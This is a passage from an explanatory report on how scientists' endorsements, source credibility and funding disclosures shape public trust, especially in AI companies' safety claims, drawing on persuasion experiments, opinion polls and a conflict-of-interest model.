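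Across all students, agreement was 0.42 standard deviations higher when the message was attributed to the Carnegie Commission rather than the high-school class, and 0.72 higher when the arguments were strong rather than weak. But the Commission's name made a statistically significant difference only to students who thought the exam was ten years away. Those who might have to take it paid more attention to the arguments. This experiment alone is fairly weak evidence that a personal stake reduces the effect of expertise, because that result was only just statistically significant.

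A parent whose child uses a chatbot has a strong personal reason to examine the evidence for its age check rather than rely on a professor's title, but a quotation from the professor at launch may give the parent little else to go on.

The Missouri students also judged the author's qualifications partly by the arguments. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated those qualifications 6.8 when the report came from the Commission and 5.7 when it came from the high-school class. Argument quality made a bigger difference, with ratings of 7.6 for strong arguments and 4.9 for weak ones. Inferring expertise from good arguments is sensible, as long as listeners can tell a good argument from one that merely sounds technical.

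### The size of the effect

*Source effects in communication and persuasion research* (Wilson and Sherrell, 1993), a review that combines many experiments, found that changing the source accounted for an average of 9 percent of the variance in how far a message persuaded participants. That average covers only studies that reported significant findings. Since studies with weak effects are less likely to reach significance, 9 percent is probably too high.

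Kumkale and colleagues used a measure called *d*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{average agreement, credible source} - \text{average agreement, less credible source}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

From 53 studies with 4,502 participants, they estimated a *d* of 0.42 immediately after the message and 0.23 about two weeks later. If opinions follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.42 means that about 62 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw the credible source would agree with the message more than a randomly chosen person who saw the other source. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. After two weeks, it is about 56 percent. A *d* of 0.42 corresponds to about 4 percent of the variance, less than half of Wilson and Sherrell's estimate.

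Even 0.42 may overstate the effect of an ordinary endorsement. Kumkale and colleagues left out experiments in which participants didn't notice that one source was meant to be more credible than the other, so their figure covers only cases where people saw a difference in credibility.

The effect also depends heavily on what people bring with them, as these estimates of *d* from the same review show.

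| Participants | Immediately | At the later test |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No earlier opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Earlier opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Earlier opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Personal stakes mattered less than the Missouri experiment would suggest. Among people who already had an opinion, the effect was nearly the same for topics with little bearing on their lives (*d* = 0.31) as for topics with a direct bearing (*d* = 0.33). Among people with no prior opinion, only two studies involved high stakes, too few to settle the question. How much people already know and think about a subject therefore predicts a name's influence better than how much the subject affects them.

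Many people have a general opinion about AI, but hardly anyone already has one about whether a particular model's safeguards against weapons requests work. A scientist's name should therefore change what people believe about those safeguards more than what they believe about AI in general. Readers are also less able to notice when the scientist is wrong about the safeguards.

### Expert in what?

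Many experiments vary a source's apparent expertise and honesty together. Oppenheimer, for example, knew more about atomic energy than the editors of *Pravda*, and American students in 1951 also thought him far more honest. The Missouri experiment came closer to varying expertise alone, because nobody had a particular reason to think a high-school class was lying.

Rodrigo Reyes Cordova, a doctoral researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, tested whether people care if an expert's field fits the claim. The 1,054 American adults in the study saw four claims, about immigration and crime, taxes and government revenue, genetically modified food, and climate change. Some participants saw a claim attributed to an expert from a particular field, such as an economist or a sociologist, some saw it attributed to "a scientist", and some saw no source. *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert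 labels still matter* (Dolan, 2025) reports that naming any kind of expert modestly raised the perceived accuracy of the claims, but that the expert's field had no consistent effect.

The increase came mainly from two of the four claims. Attributing the claim that taxing corporations and the rich reduces government income to a specific expert made it more believable to both liberals and conservatives. An expert's name also made the claim about the human causes of climate change more believable to conservatives, but it didn't change liberals' ratings. Liberals were already more inclined to accept the climate claim, so their ratings may have had less room to rise.

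Differences in the messages may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that a credible source does no better than no source. The messages that Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed were typically a page or two long and contained several arguments. Reyes Cordova's participants saw bare claims and had nothing else to judge by, so they may have relied more on the label. A one-sentence quotation in a product announcement is more like the bare claims.

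For *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,700 Americans to rate invented profiles of academics. Respondents considered senior scientists and those at highly ranked institutions more credible, but here too the scientist's field made no significant difference.

Anderson's ladder of competence, by contrast, ranks a scientist from another field far below a specialist. If the public mostly responds to rank and to the word "scientist", a company can get much of the benefit of a specialist's endorsement from someone poorly placed to judge the claim. The evidence for this is still indirect. Reyes Cordova's experts came from fields with some connection to public policy, and readers of the profiles in the other experiment were not asked to match a scientist to a safety claim. Neither experiment compared, say, an astronomer's word with a computer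 scientist's on whether an age check is reliable.

### Many scientists at once

A company can also present several scientists who agree. The closest well-studied case is consensus messaging, in which campaigners tell people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change.

Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans. They asked participants to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed, and to rate their own belief in human-caused climate change from 0 to 100 at each level. In the control group of 847 people, who received no other information, each additional 10 percentage points of agreement raised belief by about 2.4 points, so going from 50 to 99 percent agreement raised it by about 12 points.

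The participants also rated the scientists' skill, meaning their ability to find out the truth, and their bias, meaning their tendency to take a position whatever the evidence. As agreement rose, participants on average thought the scientists in the majority were more skilled but also more biased. Both conclusions make sense, since scientists might agree because they are all good at their jobs or because they share a prejudice.

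Orchinik and colleagues estimated that these changed views of the scientists accounted for about 45 percent of the effect of consensus on belief in the control group. In two further samples, the figures were 40 percent and 9 percent. Perceived skill accounted for most of that share each time. The estimates come from a statistical model of how people's answers varied together, which is weaker evidence of cause and effect than random assignment would be. The wide range suggests that the share depends on who is answering and how researchers ask.

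They also tested two short texts by random assignment. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief in climate change by about 2.4 points, on top of the effect of the consensus figure. A paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias had a less certain effect on belief and did little to reduce perceived bias. If an AI company adds a few lines about its reviewers' independence, they may likewise do little to reduce readers' suspicions, although this prediction rests on the result for only one paragraph about climate science.

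Individual responses varied widely around the averages. About a quarter of the control group tended to believe less in climate change as the consensus grew, and 54 percent lowered their belief when the consensus rose from 97 to 99 percent. Some of this may be noise in how people used a 100-point scale, but some participants may also have found near-perfect agreement suspicious. The pattern may also differ outside the United States. Orchinik and colleagues cite research across about 60 countries in which consensus messages worked among liberals but not other groups.

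A consensus figure such as "97 percent" reflects the scientists who disagree as well as those who agree, but a handful of company endorsements does not. Readers who treat five favorable professors in a press release as a consensus may conclude that the professors are especially skilled, when the company may have picked them because they agreed.

### What an endorsement costs the endorser

An endorsement can also change what people think of the person or institution that gives it. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how people reacted to learning that *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, had endorsed Joe Biden for president. The news lowered Donald Trump supporters' trust in the journal.

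Alabrese and colleagues found a comparable loss of credibility for individual scientists who appeared partisan. Their experiment used invented profiles with posts based on real tweets, which made some scientists look politically neutral and others moderately or strongly partisan. Respondents rated strongly Republican scientists 39 percent less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11 percent less credible. They rated moderate Republicans 9 percent less credible and moderate Democrats 7 percent less. They were also less willing to read the partisans' work. The main results held up in a second sample of 2,000 people.

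Much of the penalty for partisan scientists came from respondents in the opposing party. Democratic respondents rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally and rated Republican scientists lower, while Republican respondents generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. A scientist who takes sides can therefore lose one audience's trust while keeping another's.

Praising an AI company's safeguards differs from backing a candidate, and scientists don't always lose credibility when they take a public position. Alabrese and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which advocacy barely affected the credibility of climate scientists, except when they supported nuclear power. Scientists who endorse a technical claim within their own field may do little harm to their credibility. The risk is probably greater where people have strong feelings about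 the company or where AI policy has become partisan, because the endorsement then also shows which side the scientist is on.

A penalty that depends on the audience's loyalties does not make an endorsement more believable, because it is no higher when the claim is false. It falls both on a scientist who tested the safeguards for a month and on one who watched a demonstration. The penalty may even keep the careful scientist quiet. When Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, many said they hesitated to share political views on social media, and on average they expected to lose more credibility than the experiment had found.

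## Whom does the public believe about AI safety?

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and nearly nine in ten want independent reviewers to check powerful AI systems before release. This seems to give companies a reason to quote university scientists, although when economists compared scientists with news outlets as sources on AI, the content of the message changed opinions far more than the source did. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on what happens when a scientist vouches for a real AI company's safety claim.

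### Companies, universities and government

Only 3 percent of American adults have a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 21 percent have some, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026). Another 29 percent do not have much, and 45 percent have none. Gallup found in a 2026 survey with Bentley University that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined. According to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*, 31 percent of respondents did not trust businesses at all.

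Americans have more confidence in higher education than in large technology companies. In a Gallup (2026) survey conducted between June 1 and 15, 38 percent of respondents had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in higher education, compared with 20 percent for large technology companies. A professor's employer therefore starts with almost twice as much public confidence as a large technology company. Small businesses were far ahead of both, at 67 percent. These figures are not about AI safety, and some people may be thinking of tuition fees when they rate universities.

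The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked American adults whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. The trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies, and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody. When asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, respondents put technology companies fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations.

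Americans want the government to control AI but have doubts about how well it will do so. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. A month earlier, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that less than half of adults trust information from government agencies.

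Whether people trust a company more than the government depends on the question. In June 2026, a survey of 1,690 adults for Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) included the question "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Thirty percent chose the US government and 14 percent chose Anthropic. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It reports net trust, the share of people who trust an institution to use AI responsibly minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14, higher than the federal government.

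Both results can be right because they concern different tasks. Someone might expect a government agency to misuse AI but still prefer that an AI product be judged by the agency rather than by the company that made it. As O'Neill said of the greengrocers, people need to know what they would be trusting someone to do.

In the Verasight survey, 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. A scientist's endorsement could influence this group most, since in the experiments that Kumkale and colleagues reviewed, the source of a message had the largest effect on people with no earlier opinion.

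Independent checks on AI are very popular. In the Verasight survey, 89 percent supported requiring third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Gallup also found majority support for independent expert testing in its 2025 research with SCSP, a technology policy group.

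People who want AI systems inspected may still not believe a particular inspector's report, and most people have probably never heard of METR or its competitors. They may also wonder whether a reviewer is independent. When Verasight asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43 percent of respondents thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. People who distrust a company's policy proposals may distrust the scientists it quotes just as much.

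### How AI scientists compare with other scientists

The American public rates AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) analyzed surveys from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Respondents used a 1-to-5 scale to rate 13 statements about whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, and whether science corrects itself and brings benefits.

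The table shows average ratings for eight of the statements, where higher numbers are more favorable. The ratings of AI scientists and scientists in general come from a February 2025 survey of 1,716 adults, and those of climate scientists come from a November 2023 survey of 1,538.

| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
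| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating of AI scientists to the fear of unintended consequences, which is part of what they call prudence. AI scientists did score lowest on unintended consequences, but they trail scientists in general by more on trustworthiness (0.59 points, compared with 0.52). The gap in competence is only 0.26, and the gaps in catching mistakes and preventing fraud are even smaller. People seem to think AI scientists know what they are doing but are less sure of their motives and of where the work will lead. That is a problem for endorsements, which depend on readers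 taking the scientist's word.

A later survey, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), found similar worries about the technology itself. Of 2,519 American adults surveyed in October 2025, about 70 percent at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 52 percent expected valuable ones.

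AI scientists may also seem out of step with the public because experts are much more hopeful about AI. The Next Web (2026) reported that in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of the public thought AI would be good for the country over the following two decades. A skeptical reader could attribute an AI scientist's reassurance about a product to the profession's general optimism rather than to an assessment of that product.

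The Annenberg surveys asked about AI science as a whole, so some respondents may have been thinking of professors and others of company engineers. The low ratings may therefore partly reflect distrust of companies. If so, people would probably rate a university researcher with no company ties higher than the table suggests. That would fit the Future of Life Institute's finding that university AI researchers are among the trusted sources.

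If the ratings carry over to endorsements, a company might persuade more people by quoting "a scientist" than "an AI scientist", even though the AI scientist is usually better able to judge the claim.

Opinion of AI scientists hardly divides along political lines. In 2025, liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general that year and had been 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Eom and colleagues also found that similar shares of Democrats (49 percent) and Republicans (47 percent) considered AI highly risky for society. A scientist who endorses an AI safety claim may therefore avoid much of the partisan penalty that Alabrese and colleagues measured.

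Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a February survey, found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people are warier of AI than of other science. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 Americans to read short news excerpts about advances in either AI or other science. Each person read one excerpt on language, one on medicine and one on personal relationships. Readers trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in relationships.

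The two groups read about different advances, so some of the gap may come from the examples. For instance, the AI excerpt on relationships was about romance with chatbots, which many people might distrust for reasons that have little to do with AI research. Still, the variation suggests a scientist endorsing a medical AI system would face less resistance than one endorsing an AI companion.

### Scientists and news outlets as sources

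In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested whether a scientist's authority makes a claim about AI more persuasive. They recruited 2,142 American adults online and randomly divided them into five groups. Two groups read that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings, and two read that AI's own electricity use could rival that of whole countries. Within each pair, the texts were almost identical except that one credited scientists and the other credited a news article. The fifth group read no text.

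Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The table shows how much each text changed ratings compared with that group, after adjusting for differences between participants.

| Message | Credited to scientists | Credited to a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
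| AI uses too much energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from a positive to a negative text lowered the ratings by about 50 points, while switching the source changed them by about 2 points at most. The source had a statistically significant effect on only one of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, whether people preferred an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

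This seems to conflict with the older experiments in which a credible source was moderately more persuasive, but those experiments usually compared a respected source with a doubtful one, such as *Pravda*. A news article is an ordinary place to learn about research, and readers may have assumed that the journalist got the figures from scientists. The study therefore doesn't rule out that a scientist's endorsement would make a distrusted company's claim more persuasive.

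The texts also gave readers facts to consider besides the source. According to the negative text, putting AI into every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland. Brodeur and colleagues attribute their results to framing, meaning whether a text presents its subject positively or negatively, but the positive and negative texts also contained different facts. A professor who calls a product's safeguards "strong" gives readers no comparable facts, so the professor's title may influence them more.

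People also respond more to some AI risks than to others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about these risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. People may therefore also pay more attention to a psychologist's reassurance about a chatbot's teen protections than to a computer scientist's reassurance about catastrophic risk, but the test covered only warnings.

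A live speaker can greatly change people's beliefs, at least for a few hours. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. Of the attendees who knew little about the topic, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

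The difference between novices and experts fits the earlier finding that sources have more influence on people who know less. But the attendees had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the results don't separate the speaker's effect from that of the arguments.

### What companies say about themselves

A company can also try to win trust by describing how it works, without a scientist's endorsement. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, tested such descriptions on 600 people in Singapore in February 2024. Each participant graded 40 short profiles of imaginary AI companies, and the researchers analyzed the last 27. They varied five features at random to estimate how much each one added to a company's grade. A company with the worst level of every feature would get about 2.9 points.

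- **Transparency.** Providing full explanations of how the technology works added 1.8 points compared with providing none. Selective explanations added 0.9.
- **Public benefit.** Envisioning the technology's benefits for society and listening to customers added 1.5 points compared with doing neither. Envisioning the benefits without listening added 0.7.
- **Outside standards.** Following international standards added 0.6 points compared with following the company's own rules. National standards added 0.5.
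- **Data.** Training on a large amount of public data instead of a small amount added 0.4 points. A small dataset designed for the task added almost nothing.
- **Reliability.** Working in a variety of complex environments, and not just standard ones, added 0.1 points.

Reading that a company provided explanations raised participants' trust by 1.8 points, although they never saw the explanations. Any company could make that statement, yet it raised trust about thirteen times as much as a description of better performance. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people assumed the technology would work well enough for their ordinary needs, which is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts emails but less so for one that talks to teenagers in distress.

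The experiment probably exaggerates how much people would notice such statements in real life, because participants compared dozens of profiles in a row. They were also relatively young and well educated, and they had no real company's reputation to consider. People might be more skeptical of an actual company that promised full explanations, especially if it had broken such a promise before.

Prissé and colleagues left certification out of the experiment because experts thought it did not yet mean much in practice. Their closest evidence is the gain of about half a point for outside standards. A certification label might work similarly, by showing people that someone other than the company had set the test. But people who read in a profile that a company follows a standard don't learn whether anyone has checked, and a label might have a larger effect if they believed that an inspector had.

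Labels don't always affect belief, however. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which messages were just as persuasive when labeled as AI-written. That label identifies the source of a message rather than the safety of a product, so it is only loosely comparable to a safety certificate. Like the energy experiment, though, this one shows that people can learn something important about a source and still respond mainly to the message.

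### Trust, belief and behavior

People may use something they say they distrust. A February survey by YouGov (2026) found that 58 percent of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, while 63 percent had used it. At least 21 percent must therefore have used AI despite having little or no trust in it. So a survey showing that an endorsement raised trust would not show that the endorsement changed anyone's behavior.

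People's beliefs about AI can also change without changing how they plan to use it. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the positive texts made people much more optimistic about AI's effect on the environment but didn't increase how much they expected to use chatbots. The negative texts lowered expected use by about 9 points on the 200-point scale. These were only people's predictions about their own behavior, made minutes after reading a paragraph.

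Trust in companies may also affect what people want from the government. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of Americans and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while those who trusted the government more were more likely to support it. An endorsement that made people trust a company might therefore weaken support for regulating it. The survey can't show that trust has this effect, because people who dislike regulation may be more likely to trust companies in the first place.

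No published experiment appears to compare scientists, executives and former employees as messengers on AI risk. The closest studies each cover only part of this question. Brodeur and colleagues varied whether a claim about AI came from scientists, but the claim wasn't about safety and no company made it. Prissé and colleagues studied assurances about AI companies, but the companies were fictional and no scientist vouched for them. Older experiments on credible sources measured the effect of a scientist's name, but on subjects such as atomic submarines.

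Together, these studies suggest that a scientist's endorsement would modestly increase belief in an AI company's safety claim, mostly among people who have no opinion yet. This is a guess, and the effect could disappear if readers noticed that the company had chosen the scientist.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show parents a real company's claim about its age check, alone or with an endorsement from an executive, a paid adviser, an independent scientist or a former employee. They could then ask the parents how likely the claim is to be true and offer them a real choice, such as whether to turn on extra controls for their child. The test should include some claims that later turned out to be false. Otherwise it would show whether endorsements make people more confident, but not whether they help people tell true safety claims from false ones.

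## What happens to trust when a scientist's funding is disclosed?

People usually trust a finding less when they learn that the scientist had a stake in it. In a survey of economists and ordinary Americans, trust fell by an average of 28 percent. But psychiatrists who came across a funding statement while reading hardly reacted to it, and in some experiments advisers gave worse advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. How much less readers should trust a funded finding depends mainly on how much room the funder and the scientist had to shape the result, and readers can seldom tell that from a line naming the funder.

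### Nine papers and their disclosures

In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge nine vignettes, short invented cases that each gave a study's main finding. Participants rated how much they believed the finding, then read a disclosure and rated how it changed their trust on a seven-point scale from complete distrust to complete trust. The researchers varied the details at random. For a paper on a profitable stock-trading strategy, one participant might learn that a company using such strategies had paid the author a $10,000 consulting fee, and another that it had given the author a $1 million research grant.

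Participants knew that the papers came from highly reputable journals and, in nearly every vignette, that the author had disclosed the conflict of interest. Their answers therefore mostly reflect the conflict itself rather than suspicion of shoddy work or a cover-up.

Three groups took part in the autumn of 2023: a representative sample of 1,500 American adults, leading economists from research networks in the United States and Europe, and a broader group of academic economists. Only 18 percent of the leading economists and 8 percent of the broader group responded, and people who worry about conflicts of interest may have been more likely to respond. Two vignettes about scientific tests offer some reassurance about this bias, because the economists' trust fell about as much as the public's, by 42 to 44 percent. On the seven economics vignettes, trust fell by 34 percent among the public, 29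 percent among the broader group of economists and 25 percent among the leading economists.

The percentages depend partly on how the researchers converted participants' answers into numbers. Participants picked phrases, and Barrios and colleagues counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20 percent fall and "seriously" less as a 50 percent fall. When they asked the language model GPT-4 Omni to convert the same phrases, it gave 50 and 75 percent. The comparisons between conflicts of interest are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

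| What participants learned | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| A company paid the author a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| A company paid the author a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| The author was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% |
| The paper used private company data and favored the industry | −27% |
| The paper used private company data and went against the industry | −13% |
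| A company supplied the data and kept a right to review the paper | −52% |
| A company supplied the data and waived that right | +12% |

A fee a hundred times larger reduced trust in the author by only 7 more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues take this as a sign that bias comes more from motivated reasoning, in which people talk themselves into convenient conclusions, than from scientists selling their results. But the answers are evidence only of what people believe about money's influence, which may differ from its actual effect. They suggest that an AI company won't reassure many readers by describing an adviser's fee as modest.

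The source of the money mattered more. Trust fell by 21 percent when participants learned that the US Justice Department had paid the author $400,000 as an expert witness in a similar case, and by 36 percent when a private company had paid the same amount.

Trust fell most in the vignette about control over publication rather than payment. This vignette is probably the closest to an outside test of an AI model, since the tester needs the company's permission for access. Waiving the right to review raised trust by 23 percent among ordinary economists and 19 percent among leading ones, but by only 3 percent among the public, too little to distinguish from zero. An AI company that gives up its right to review may therefore gain trust among other researchers but little among anyone else.

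Economists' trust fell less when the paper was in their own field. When a trading company had paid the trading paper's author $1 million in consulting fees, financial economists lowered their trust by 15 percent, while economists who study competition between firms lowered theirs by 36 percent. For a paper on supermarket mergers by a highly paid expert witness, competition specialists lowered their trust by 23 percent and financial economists by 39 percent.

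Barrios and colleagues conclude that researchers underestimate the bias of their closest colleagues. Specialists didn't trust papers in their own field less to begin with, as they should have if they had simply expected more conflicts there. But the survey didn't measure actual bias, so specialists may instead judge their own field correctly and others too harshly. Either way, AI researchers may forgive a colleague's company funding more readily than outsiders do.

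### Why a 28 percent fall becomes a 39 percent loss of value

Barrios and colleagues also estimate that a paper with a conflict of interest is worth 39 percent less than an identical paper without one. This is larger than the 28 percent drop in trust because readers already suspect some papers before they see any disclosure.

Their model starts from the post-study probability, the chance that a finding is true once a study has reported it. Let π be the chance that the claim was true beforehand, 1 − β the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect), and α its chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. For an unbiased study,

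$$PSP = \frac{(1-\beta)\pi}{(1-\beta)\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

The top line is the number of correct positive findings, and the bottom line is the number of all positive findings. Suppose researchers test 200 claims, half of them true, with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate. They report 80 real effects and 5 spurious ones, so a reported finding has a 94 percent chance of being true.

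Now suppose a conflict turns a share *u* of the negative results into positive ones, much as the company's money turned half of the scientist's rejections into endorsements in the age-check example. The formula becomes

$$PSP_{bias} = \frac{(1-\beta)\pi + \beta\pi u}{(1-\beta)\pi + \beta\pi u + [\alpha + (1-\alpha)u](1-\pi)}$$

If *u* is one half, the researchers report 90 real effects and 52.5 spurious ones, so a reported finding has a 63 percent chance of being true. A reader should be about a third less confident in the conflicted paper's finding (1 − 63/94).

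A reader who doesn't know whether a paper is conflicted should start somewhere between 94 and 63 percent, or at about 76 percent if 60 percent of papers on the subject are conflicted. Reading the disclosure then lowers the figure from 76 to 63 percent, a fall of only 16 percent, because the reader had already applied the rest of the discount without knowing whether this author deserved it.

Barrios and colleagues took these inputs from research on central banks. In that research, every paper with a central-bank author found that the banks' bond-buying programs had a significant effect on economic output, compared with half of the other papers. In the survey's nearest equivalent, the vignette about a Justice Department expert witness, trust fell by 14.5 percent, close to the 16 percent the model predicts.

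Writing *r* for the fall in trust and λ for the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, the loss of value is

$$\text{loss of value} = \frac{r}{1-\lambda(1-r)}$$

To estimate λ, the researchers went through five years of papers in the *American Economic Review* and found a potential conflict in 39 percent of them. With *r* at 0.28, the loss of value is 0.28/0.72, or 39 percent. (It is a coincidence that both figures are 39.)

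The 39 percent loss is less certain than the 28 percent fall because it depends on respondents having had a realistic idea of how common conflicts of interest are. Few members of the public probably knew what share of papers in an economics journal has such a conflict. If they expected fewer conflicts than there are, the loss of value would be closer to 28 percent.

In the model, hidden conflicts also hurt independent scientists. In the central-bank example, readers should have 94 percent confidence in a paper with no conflict, but they start at 76 percent because they can't tell it apart from papers with conflicts. Saying "no conflicts" helps only if readers believe it. Among the economists in the survey, 78 percent said that their own disclosures had been adequate, but only 2 percent said the same of economists in general.

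### Why some readers don't react

People react strongly to company involvement when an experiment makes it obvious. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told 526 Americans about a proposed study of trans fats in food. The study's partners were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Including Kellogg's lowered the perceived fairness of the research by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, on genetically modified grains, it lowered perceived fairness by 0.73 points among 627 people.

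Adding respected partners did not cancel out the effect of a company's involvement. In the trans-fat experiment, Purdue alone scored 5.2 for fairness, Kellogg's alone 3.6, and the two together 4.2. Adding the advocacy group raised fairness by 0.41 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, while adding the university had no clear effect in either. An AI company that funds joint research with a university to improve its own reputation may therefore hurt the university's reputation more than it helps its own.

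In a third experiment, 222 people described a partnership in their own words. When it included Kellogg's, 77 percent of the answers contained a negative comment, compared with 28 percent when it didn't. The partnership reminded one participant of the tobacco industry. But participants in all three experiments judged research that had not yet begun, so they had no results to weigh against the company's name. Besley and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed to identify the partners correctly, so the findings cover only people who had noticed whether Kellogg's was involved.

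Physicians reacted similarly when they knew that a study was about funding disclosure. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues told 269 internists the purpose of their study and gave them summaries of invented trials of invented drugs, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). The trials varied in rigor and funder. NEJM reported that the internists had more confidence in rigorous trials, less in trials funded by drug companies, and the most in those funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. According to Barrios and colleagues, they were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after a government-funded one.

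A Dutch experiment with a similar design found no such effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), 395 psychiatrists completed a survey about the summary of an invented trial of "vinquerine", a fictional antipsychotic. Half of the versions disclosed that a drug company had funded the trial and that one of its authors was a consultant for the company. The psychiatrists rated the summary's credibility at 4.64 on a ten-point scale with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. Given the margin of error, the disclosure could have lowered credibility by up to about half a point, but not by a large amount.

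When asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence study results, participants gave an average agreement of 8 out of 10. They also rated a trial in which the new drug beat an established one 0.81 points less credible than one in which it did not. A separate trial among general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

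The results probably differ largely because only some of the studies drew participants' attention to the funding. Kesselheim's internists knew that the study was about funding, and Barrios and colleagues asked participants directly how the disclosure changed their trust, which suggests that it should. Tijdink and colleagues told the psychiatrists only that the study was about how psychiatrists evaluate research. The psychiatrists had to notice the funding themselves, remember that funding can bias a trial, and apply that to the summary they were reading. People who see an expert quoted in an AI company's announcement are in much the same position as the psychiatrists.

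The psychiatrists may also have discounted the trial before they read about the funding. If they assumed that a company had paid for any trial of a new drug, they learned nothing from the disclosure. If conflicted trials are worth 39 percent less, and readers expect nine in ten trials of this kind to be conflicted, then by Barrios and colleagues' formula a disclosure should lower trust by only 6 percent. The low credibility scores for every version fit this explanation, although the summary's deliberate flaws, including a small sample, may also have lowered them.

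People also seem to react less to disclosures in their work than in surveys. Barrios and colleagues cite a study of a list that recommends important new research to family doctors. Disclosing industry ties lowered a paper's chance of being listed by 7 to 16.5 percent. In the two economics journals that Barrios and colleagues examined themselves, other researchers cited papers with conflicts of interest about as often as papers without them.

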